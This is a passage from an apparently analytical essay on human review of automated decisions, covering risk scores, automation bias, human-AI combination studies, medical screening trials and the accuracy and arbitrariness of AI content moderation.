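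Yet the same blueprint keeps a human requirement for dismissals, partly because losing a job does unique harm and partly because employment law already has to identify when it happens. *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) repeats this ban on automated dismissals and adds a right to accurate decisions about one's employment. Workers could get written reasons, discuss the facts with a competent person who has authority, ask for a human review, and have mistakes corrected. The other measures apply to whole systems, with employers consulting workers' representatives beforehand and assessing the software's effects every year. BT, the British telecoms company, did something similar when it designed software to assign repair jobs. The workers it would direct helped to shape it and kept some say over their schedules.

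Adams-Prassl's verdict on the right is therefore harsher than the accompanying proposals. Those proposals would protect a dismissed worker better than Article 22 of the GDPR, which has exceptions.

### What defenders of a human decision can reply

People are owed more than accuracy. If accuracy were enough, a court could skip the trial whenever a model predicted verdicts well enough. The arguments from dignity and role-reversibility give reasons to hold the trial anyway, and Huq partly concedes this by including due process in the proposed right. But if due process sometimes requires an identifiable person to be accountable for the reply to someone's objection, a well-calibrated machine decision will sometimes need a human.

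Somebody must also decide what counts as an error and which errors matter most. In the bail example, the court could jail fewer reliable people in group A by releasing some of those scored at 60%, but it would then treat the same risk differently depending on the group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that due process requires equal false positive rates in detention cases. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using these rates to measure fairness at all, and Huq (2019) would look at the net burden on a racial minority. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) says that these conflicts can lead to "difficult stakeholder choices", which more data can't settle. In practice, programmers often make these choices, which is why Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*,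 treat them as a source of constitutional danger. This is a strong argument for human supervision of the system, preferably with a legislature making the choice openly, but it doesn't entitle any particular defendant to a human judge.

Calibration also describes groups, whereas people complain about their own cases. The software that flagged Catherine Taylor might have been right about 95% of applicants and still wrong about her. Huq replies that a single error is not necessarily a wrong, since even the standard of proof in criminal trials allows some false convictions. But as with the satirist's comment, a tolerable error rate does not justify leaving a known error in place. Once Taylor shows that the background check confused her with someone else, correcting the mistake takes minutes. Huq's worry about undeserving appeals also matters less here, because an official can check an identity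 document far more reliably than a claim of hardship. The objection is weaker for predictions because, as with the borrower who repays, one outcome cannot show that a score was wrong.

Showing that a risk score is inaccurate takes data about many people. Suppose the software assigns a 20% chance of missing trial to people who actually miss it 15% of the time. Among 100 of them, about 15 would miss trial instead of the predicted 20, but even if the score were correct, 15 or fewer would miss trial about one time in eight. Among 1,000, about 150 would miss trial instead of 200, a gap that chance would almost never explain. The court may have records on 1,000 people, but a defendant can't show the error from a single case.

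Even a high error rate may be hard to interpret. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* (2025) describes a Minnesota lawsuit alleging that an insurer used a model with a 90% error rate to refuse care to elderly patients. The plaintiffs base that figure on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, but patients who appeal are not a random sample. Companies also resist sharing the data. Uber refused requests from drivers who wanted to pool their records for negotiations about working conditions, and an Amsterdam court rejected its argument for refusing in 2021. Adams-Prassl and colleagues would therefore give workers' representatives direct access to such data.

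Sometimes nobody has the data to test a score. If a court jails everyone scored at 60%, it never learns how many of them would have turned up. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose requiring agencies to set aside a random sample of cases for officials to decide without the software. People in the sample would get a human decision only because the agency needed a comparison. If courts did the same, judges would presumably release some people who would have been jailed because of their scores, and whether those people turned up would help to test the score.

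### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is factual, though some would remain whatever the evidence showed. The case for a right to a better decision depends on software making fewer of the errors that matter, in the task at hand, than the people who would otherwise decide. Huq's evidence for this comes mostly from predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend. It provides little information about how well software can determine whether a comment is ironic or a driver's excuse is true.

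In the housing example, a reviewer who accepted 5% of the unfounded appeals instead of 15% would make 10 new errors while still correcting 30, so the appeals would be well worth having. It also matters who appeals. Huq gives good reasons to expect that the well-off will appeal more, but no figures for how often appeals of automated decisions are unfounded.

Audits also have to lead to repairs. MiDAS falsely accused people for about two years, and a right to a better system would have helped them little if nobody had enforced it during that time. Individual review seems wasteful compared with a working audit, but it may be people's only protection if no audit happens.

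Huq's most important factual claim is that human review generally increases the number of errors. His evidence comes largely from studies of professionals, such as probation officers, who overrode simple risk scores, and from a line of research that goes back to 1954. If the claim also holds for reviewers who have good information and enough time, a right to human review would often harm the people it is meant to protect.

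## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

Most human-in-the-loop laws are based on the assumption, contrary to Huq's claim, that a person who checks the software's decisions will remove more errors than they add. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared that assumption with the research. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Few cite any evidence about how people work with algorithms, and those that do mostly express doubts.

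Green concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by hiring someone to approve everything. Officials who use their discretion tend to overrule the software in the wrong cases. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations sometimes make people trust wrong outputs more. The job is also badly conceived. Agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to catch its mistakes.

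Much of Green's evidence concerns simple risk scores, and all of it predates today's language models. Green left open whether better training and design might help. Later studies support much of Green's pessimism, but reviewers catch many errors in some situations.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the software raised no alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment on each kind of mistake.

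In the first, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. No AI in clinical use is wrong that often, and no patient depended on the answers, so the drop in accuracy in a real clinic could be much smaller.

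In the second study, ten British breast-screening readers looked at scans with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually large share of AI errors, but it suggests that a missing prompt can mislead a reviewer as much as a wrong answer.

Police officers have made similar mistakes with real suspects. Green reports that London officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man based solely on a match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work but also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

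People defer to people as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally whichever source it came from. An official who approves a junior colleague's recommendation may therefore be no more alert than one who approves a machine's score.

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. After seeing software make an error, people may stop using it even when they have clear evidence that it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have found this distrust mostly in predictions about the future, and automation bias mostly in tasks such as monitoring a cockpit, where there is a fact to discover. If that pattern holds, an employee checking whether a driver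 faked a trip may trust the software too much, while a loan officer predicting repayment may trust it too little.

### Overrides that favour some groups

According to Green, judges in several American jurisdictions have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In a Kentucky study that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, the racial gap grew partly because judges overruled low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. It also grew because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. This difference between counties could widen the gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

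In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers can remove discrimination from the software's own advice. They studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.

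One group of professionals decided alone. A second received advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. A third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers warned the second group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate, but this made little difference. Professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, in 55% of cases according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Tossing a coin would have matched the advice about half the time, so the professionals were not following it blindly, but their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their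 own preferences.

The experiment gave people a reason to discriminate. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic AI was more accurate than the fair one on the researchers' data (about 91% versus 85%). In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Real recruiters probably face similar pressure, so the result is still relevant. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

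A larger effect appeared when 528 people screened résumés with a simulated language model that preferred some racial groups. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI, but picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time with it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that even a moderately biased model could have this effect. The reviewers acquired the software's racial preference instead of correcting it.

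### Lost skills and two-second reviews

A reviewer may also lose the ability to decide without help. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only three months before with three months after, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, reviewers who work with AI will gradually lose the skill that the law relies on.

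Often, though, reviewers miss mistakes because they have too little time to look for them. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in batches over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company would pay for, and sent the mismatches to a company doctor. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

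That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the process sped up payments and did not keep anyone from getting care, because it took place after treatment. But patients could still receive the bill, and ProPublica found that the company expected only about 5% of them to appeal. Automation bias does not really explain this case, because it affects people who consider the evidence, and the doctors had no time to do so. They presumably had the competence and formal authority to disagree, but too little time to meet any serious legal test of meaningful involvement.

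Clyde argues that the economics make this outcome likely. A company with enough staff to review every decision as carefully as if they were making it themselves would not need the software. This argument is persuasive where a human must decide every case before the decision takes effect, but much less so where humans review decisions only on request, because that requires far fewer reviewers.

A nominal reviewer can still reassure other people. In the experiments on court decisions, even a brief human review made the decisions seem fairer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of oversight, reports that people also tend to react more positively to other uses of AI when they believe a human oversees them.

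### Human and machine together

Studies of single mechanisms do not show whether review helps on balance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the broadest answer from before 2025. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

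| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of humans or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where humans were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than humans | −0.54 |

People therefore did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The relevant comparison depends on what the law would otherwise allow. If software would decide alone, adding a reviewer for accuracy is worthwhile only if the combination beats the software. It usually did not when the AI alone did better than people alone.

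In one set of experiments, adding a human to the software lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, although the interface and the software's accuracy were the same. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. This seems plausible, though they did not test it.

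Language models have not changed the pattern much so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike in the earlier analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, which counts somewhat against Green's pessimism about explanations. However, only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and AI agents did the searching and extracted the data, with fairly small human checks.

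Most of these experiments took place outside courts and agencies. Testing reviewers in a real court is difficult because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this through a randomised trial in which a judge saw a pretrial risk score in some cases but not others.

An example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it, assigned at random. Each group should then contain about the same number of people who would offend or miss a hearing if released. The judge releases 700 people and detains 300 in each group. Of those released, 140 offend or miss a hearing in the group without the score, but only 100 do in the group with it. The score would therefore have helped the judge detain 40 more people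 who would have offended or missed a hearing, and 40 fewer who would not have.

In the actual trial, the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. This is good evidence against treating human judgement as just a source of error, at least in that court and compared with the software of the time. The language model dated from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how a current one would perform. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so judges evidently do not follow them automatically.

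### When reviewers do catch errors

The best example of reviewers correcting software comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's official records. For some families, the system wrongly retrieved zeros in place of parts of their history, so some of the scores shown were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and checked whether staff had followed the faulty ones.

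Staff did not follow the displayed scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. So staff usually had good reason when they suspected that a score was too low.

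Staff were less successful at protecting families whose scores were too high. The system labelled the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it. Some of those families probably warranted a visit anyway, since a correct score just below the threshold is still high. But a difference of nine percentage points is only modest protection against unjustified investigations, and for most scores below the mandatory range, overestimation made little difference to staff decisions.

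The staff had information the score lacked, because they had heard the phone call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The score came without an explanation, which may have helped by giving staff a reason to keep reading the records.

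Doctors who correct automatically generated notes are similarly well placed to catch errors, because they were in the room with the patient. *For the record*, a review of such software, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But wrong words are easier to notice than missing ones, so omissions tend to remain. Likewise, a caseworker who reads only a summary of a benefit claimant's letter would not know if the software had left out a hospital appointment.

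How easily reviewers can spot an error depends largely on how much effort it takes to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that police closed a bridge on a particular day, but has no comparable way to check a predicted 20% risk of default. This may be one reason why reviewing predictions so often fails.

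Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. A radiologist who recalls a patient can learn the biopsy result, but a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether detention was necessary. Feedback can also mislead reviewers. In the mammogram experiment, readers came to trust the system after ten correct suggestions in a row, and it then gave them incorrect ones.

Breast screening offers unusually favourable conditions for human review, and the largest trial there had good results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one radiologist or two should read each scan. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without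 it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The radiologists also had about 44% less reading, according to Sánchez.

This is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together, and that reducing human involvement doesn't have to make decisions worse. It does not show that the radiologists corrected the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. Results elsewhere are more mixed. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 scans, half of them showing cancer. AI support raised the share of healthy women they correctly cleared from 67% to 86%, but lowered the share of cancers they found from 81% to 75%. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39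 they had found without it.

### Checking a language model's work

A language model answers in fluent prose, and checking an answer can take nearly as much thought as writing it. In a trial with GPT-4, which is now several generations old, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians were consulting the model rather than formally reviewing its answers, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure why they gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

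Help given during the consultation has done better. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some of them with an assistant built on GPT-4o that listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of the consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. That gap might be due to chance, but automation bias would produce a gap in the same direction. One of the authors works for the assistant's maker, and the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so the benefit in an ordinary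 clinic is probably smaller.

Knowing that a model can be wrong does not seem to be enough to keep reviewers from being misled by it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Some received a model's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without the errors. The trial did not include untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

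Newer systems, called agents, also act on their own, such as by searching websites and filling in forms, and leave a record of their steps for someone to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking such records. Participants missed small errors that had large effects on the result. The researchers then tried an interface that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. If an agency used such a system to investigate appeals, a reviewer might sign the system's report with more confidence than the check justified.

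*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that can work on long tasks. Research on how well people supervise these agents is therefore thin, even though the practice is spreading.

### Reviewing software that is usually right

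As software improves, even a good reviewer can start to do more harm than good. Suppose a decision has two possible outcomes and the software is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer reverses a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its right ones. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*

Take a reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones. For every 1,000 decisions, the results are roughly these:

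| Software's accuracy | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 50 | 54 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in each row. At 99% accuracy, there are so many correct decisions that mistakenly reversing 5% of them adds more errors than the reviewer corrects. Real reviewers might reverse fewer decisions as they came to trust the software, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, since better software will have eliminated the obvious ones.

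This has already happened in some tasks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested an AI on nearly 116,000 past screening cases in which two people had read each scan and resolved any disagreement. The AI alone detected a larger share of the cancers than the first reader, the second reader or their joint decision, and its false-alarm rate was within the margin the researchers had set. A hospital that required a radiologist to confirm each of the AI's findings could no longer assume that this made patients safer.

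By the same arithmetic, human review does much better on request than when a human must decide every case beforehand, because people who appeal are more likely than average to have received a wrong decision. About 42% of the appeals against Facebook's nudity decisions in late 2024 succeeded. If all of those reversals were justified, the software had been right in only 58% of the appealed cases. For every 1,000 such appeals, the reviewer in the table would correct about 252 errors and add 29. Appeals also tend to bring new information that a prior review would lack, such as the driver's message about the bridge, and this should help the reviewer tell wrong decisions from right ones.

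The advantage could shrink if software made very few errors and people with weak cases kept appealing, as Huq expects them to. Even then, accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Crick cites research by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who distinguish correcting errors from other roles a human can have, such as justifying a decision or being accountable for it. A caseworker who doesn't make an agency's decisions more accurate can still give a claimant an answer and take responsibility for it, but the agency should then be honest about why the caseworker is there.

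A second AI could review the decisions instead, and it would at least have time to read every file. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested models from different companies on code and analysis that contained planted errors. Even when pooled, the models' reviews identified only 56.7% of those errors. People might have missed more, so this does not prove that human reviewers would do better.

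People who review one case at a time can't see some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had seen those alerts one patient at a time, and no one had recognised how badly the program performed.

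## Can machines read irony and context?

Human review helps the satirist only if people understand the post better than the software did. Much of the argument from freedom of expression depends on that assumption, which the Council of Europe also made when it recommended human review in 2018. Software has improved a great deal since then. Whether it now reads irony well enough depends on the type of tool and how much information about the post the platform gives it.

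### What each tool receives

The simplest tools look for material that people have already judged. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes software that compares new text, images, audio and video with items the company has previously found to break its rules, and usually removes exact or near-identical copies. The software has no context beyond the stored item, so a propaganda poster still matches if a historian reposts it with a caption explaining who made it. Keyword filters are cruder. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit filter that removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a ban on transgender topics covered the letters "tren".

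A classifier learns from posts that people have labelled as acceptable or not, and gives each new post a score. It can recognise an insult it has never seen before. Researchers have built classifiers that also take in the speaker's identity or the situation, but many receive only the post. Irony is difficult for these post-only classifiers because satirists often repeat the claim they are mocking, so their words closely resemble the sincere examples used in training.

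Platforms can instead give a language model their written rules along with the post. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 26,000 words in Meta's rules and about 3,000 in Bluesky's. The platform can also supply the thread, the author's earlier posts or the day's news. Context can help a great deal. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, cites research in which GPT-4o decoded up to 98.5% of disguised words, such as "unalive" for suicide, when it had context.

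### Recent test results

Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky, labelled them by hand under the platform's policy, and gave the policy to several current models. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts the model flags). On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and Bluesky's moderation system scored 0.22.

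That is a big improvement for the targets of abuse, but not necessarily for satirists, because Bluesky's older system was safer for anyone whose post merely looked abusive. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules. Gemini's precision of 0.55 and recall of 0.67 mean it caught roughly 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. Bluesky's system caught about three and wrongly flagged none.

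More detailed rules helped: when the researchers added each rule's scope and exceptions, the models flagged about half as many posts. But most of Bluesky's labels concern sexual or graphic material, and only a few, such as "intolerance", depend on what the speaker meant. The models also saw each post without its thread, so the test provides little evidence about irony in particular.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether eight systems could recognise reclaimed slurs, which are closer to irony. Members of the targeted group use these words among themselves with pride or affection. The researchers ran the systems on 300 posts that people from the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with those labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. About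 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that called every slur reclaimed would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the systems' instructions.

The results were worst for the n-word, where nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict. If platforms used these systems, Black users would lose more legitimate speech than other users.

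The audit has limits. Most of the models date from 2024, and the worst performer, which flagged every reclaimed post, was designed to screen requests to chatbots. The annotators also had an advantage, because their instructions told them to assume that the author belonged to the group. Neither a moderator nor a model can establish that from an anonymous account.

Adding definitions helped less than one might hope. The biggest gain came from ShieldGemma, whose F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 once its policy stated that reclaimed language was allowed. But it gave lower scores to derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it also became more likely to miss real abuse. Models that could explain their verdicts began to use the wording of the definitions whichever verdict they gave, so an explanation that quotes the policy correctly is weak evidence that the model applied it correctly.

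The evidence on irony itself is older, from evaluations in 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises SarcasmBench, a 2024 comparison on six datasets in which eleven language models did worse than smaller models trained specifically to detect sarcasm. *RAM-SD* (2026) is more positive. It describes language models as the state of the art, but notes that their results depend on the prompt's wording and that they have trouble with cultural nuance. The "Two buttons" comment would be a poor test of current models, because the Oversight Board's published explanation of the joke is probably in the training data of most large models.

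A good score in English may also not carry over to other places. *The Register Gap* (2026) reports that in Nigeria, switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm, which tests built from English alone miss. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages, and understand more slang and cultural nuance. But the early results it gives concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and do not show whether the systems can recognise a joke in Pidgin.

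### How often people disagree

Human labels count as the right answers in these scores, but humans often disagree with each other. Alipour and colleagues studied public moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering the five years to November 2022. About one in seven moderation actions were part of cases where moderators made conflicting decisions. Nearly half of these disputes involved a bot, typically one that had removed a comment that a person then restored. Disputes among humans alone accounted for about 7% of all actions.

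That figure is not a general rate of human disagreement, because the communities were mostly political and had volunteered to publish their logs. The logs also record a dispute only when a second moderator steps in, so they do not measure how often two people would disagree if both judged every comment. Disputes were relatively common over trolling, where moderators usually have to judge what the user intended, and rare over formatting.

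The researchers then asked six language models, including GPT-5 Mini, to approve or remove 24,000 of these comments, giving each model the community's name, description and rules. The best model's average F1 across the two outcomes was 0.61 where human moderators had not disagreed and 0.51 where they had. Random guessing would have scored about 0.50. These scores are low, but some of the removals probably happened because moderators took down a whole thread, which nobody could predict from reading one comment. In the disputed cases, the decision counted as correct was that of whoever acted last.

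Majumdar and colleagues found the same contrast between easy and hard cases among their own annotators. The annotators agreed closely when labelling posts as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.81. Two of them then judged which of two models, Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.5, had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, and their kappa was only 0.27. Where one model had called a post rude and the other safe, the two annotators agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

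Some posts may have no correct verdict for software to find. Even the Oversight Board, which has far more time than moderators do, split over the "Two buttons" comment.

### Equally accurate, different verdicts

Versions of the same classifier can also label the same post differently. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier 40 times on the same data to recognise toxic posts. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines some of the classifier's starting values and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a leading public model. For 34% of the test posts, at least one version labelled the post toxic and at least one did not. In collections where several people had labelled each post, the versions' labels sometimes differed even when the people all agreed.

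The 34% figure overstates the problem for most users, because it counts a post even if only one version disagreed. On average, two versions disagreed on about 8% of posts. Many of the posts were deliberately difficult, and the public model was right on only 58% to 68% of posts in three of the four main collections.

Even if two versions of a classifier disagreed on only 8% of posts, a rights lawyer would be troubled. Suppose a platform trains two versions that differ only in a random number used in training, and tests both on 1,000 posts. Each makes 100 mistakes, but they share only 60, so each makes 40 that the other avoids, and they disagree on 80 posts. With no reason to prefer either, the platform picks the first. If half of that version's 40 extra mistakes are wrongful removals, 20 people lose posts that the second version would have left up. The platform can truthfully tell them that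 its software is 90% accurate. But a restriction on speech needs a basis in law and a reason why it is necessary, and the random number is the only explanation for why these 20 people lost their posts rather than 20 others.

Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, and it somewhat understates the software's consistency. Once the platform has chosen a version, identical posts get identical verdicts, whereas the outcome of human moderation can depend on who is on shift. The more serious difference is on appeal, where a second moderator may understand a joke that the first missed, but the same classifier will repeat its error.

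The versions also disagreed more about attacks on some groups than on others, giving conflicting verdicts on about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and 30% of posts attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues regard this as discrimination, because some groups' protection depends more on chance than others'. However, a platform could run several versions and send the posts they disagree on to a person. The versions tended to disagree more on posts that human annotators also disagreed on, so reviewers would see many of the hard cases.

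Nobody seems to have repeated this exact experiment with current language models, which platforms can instruct through prompts instead of retraining. The closest equivalents to the random seed are the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. Chance and Chang found that the verdict on a reclaimed slur depended heavily on which vendor's system judged it. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), verdicts on hate speech varied with the model and even with the personality type the prompt assigned it, though the models were small.

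Majumdar and colleagues' results are more reassuring. When they varied how much of the policy each model received, its decisions stayed the same for 95–96% of posts. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed, and when they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. A disagreement over rules is easier to defend than a random one, because the user can argue that the platform applied the wrong rule. But Chance and Chang's results suggest that the rule a model cites may not be what produced its verdict.

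### Removals and reversals in practice

Platforms already rely heavily on automated removal, but much less where meaning matters most. Meta reported these removals of ordinary posts on Facebook in the EU for the first half of 2025:

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
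| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All reasons, including others | 23.8 million | 81% |

The 49% for hateful conduct probably includes copies of posts that people had already judged, so it may overstate how many new posts software interpreted. TikTok automates more of its moderation. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. The number of moderators it has for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

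The best way to estimate how many removals are wrong is to re-examine a random sample. According to *Precision* (2025), Meta does this, sometimes with two people checking each item and a third settling disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post, but the error rate among removals is more relevant to someone whose post was removed.

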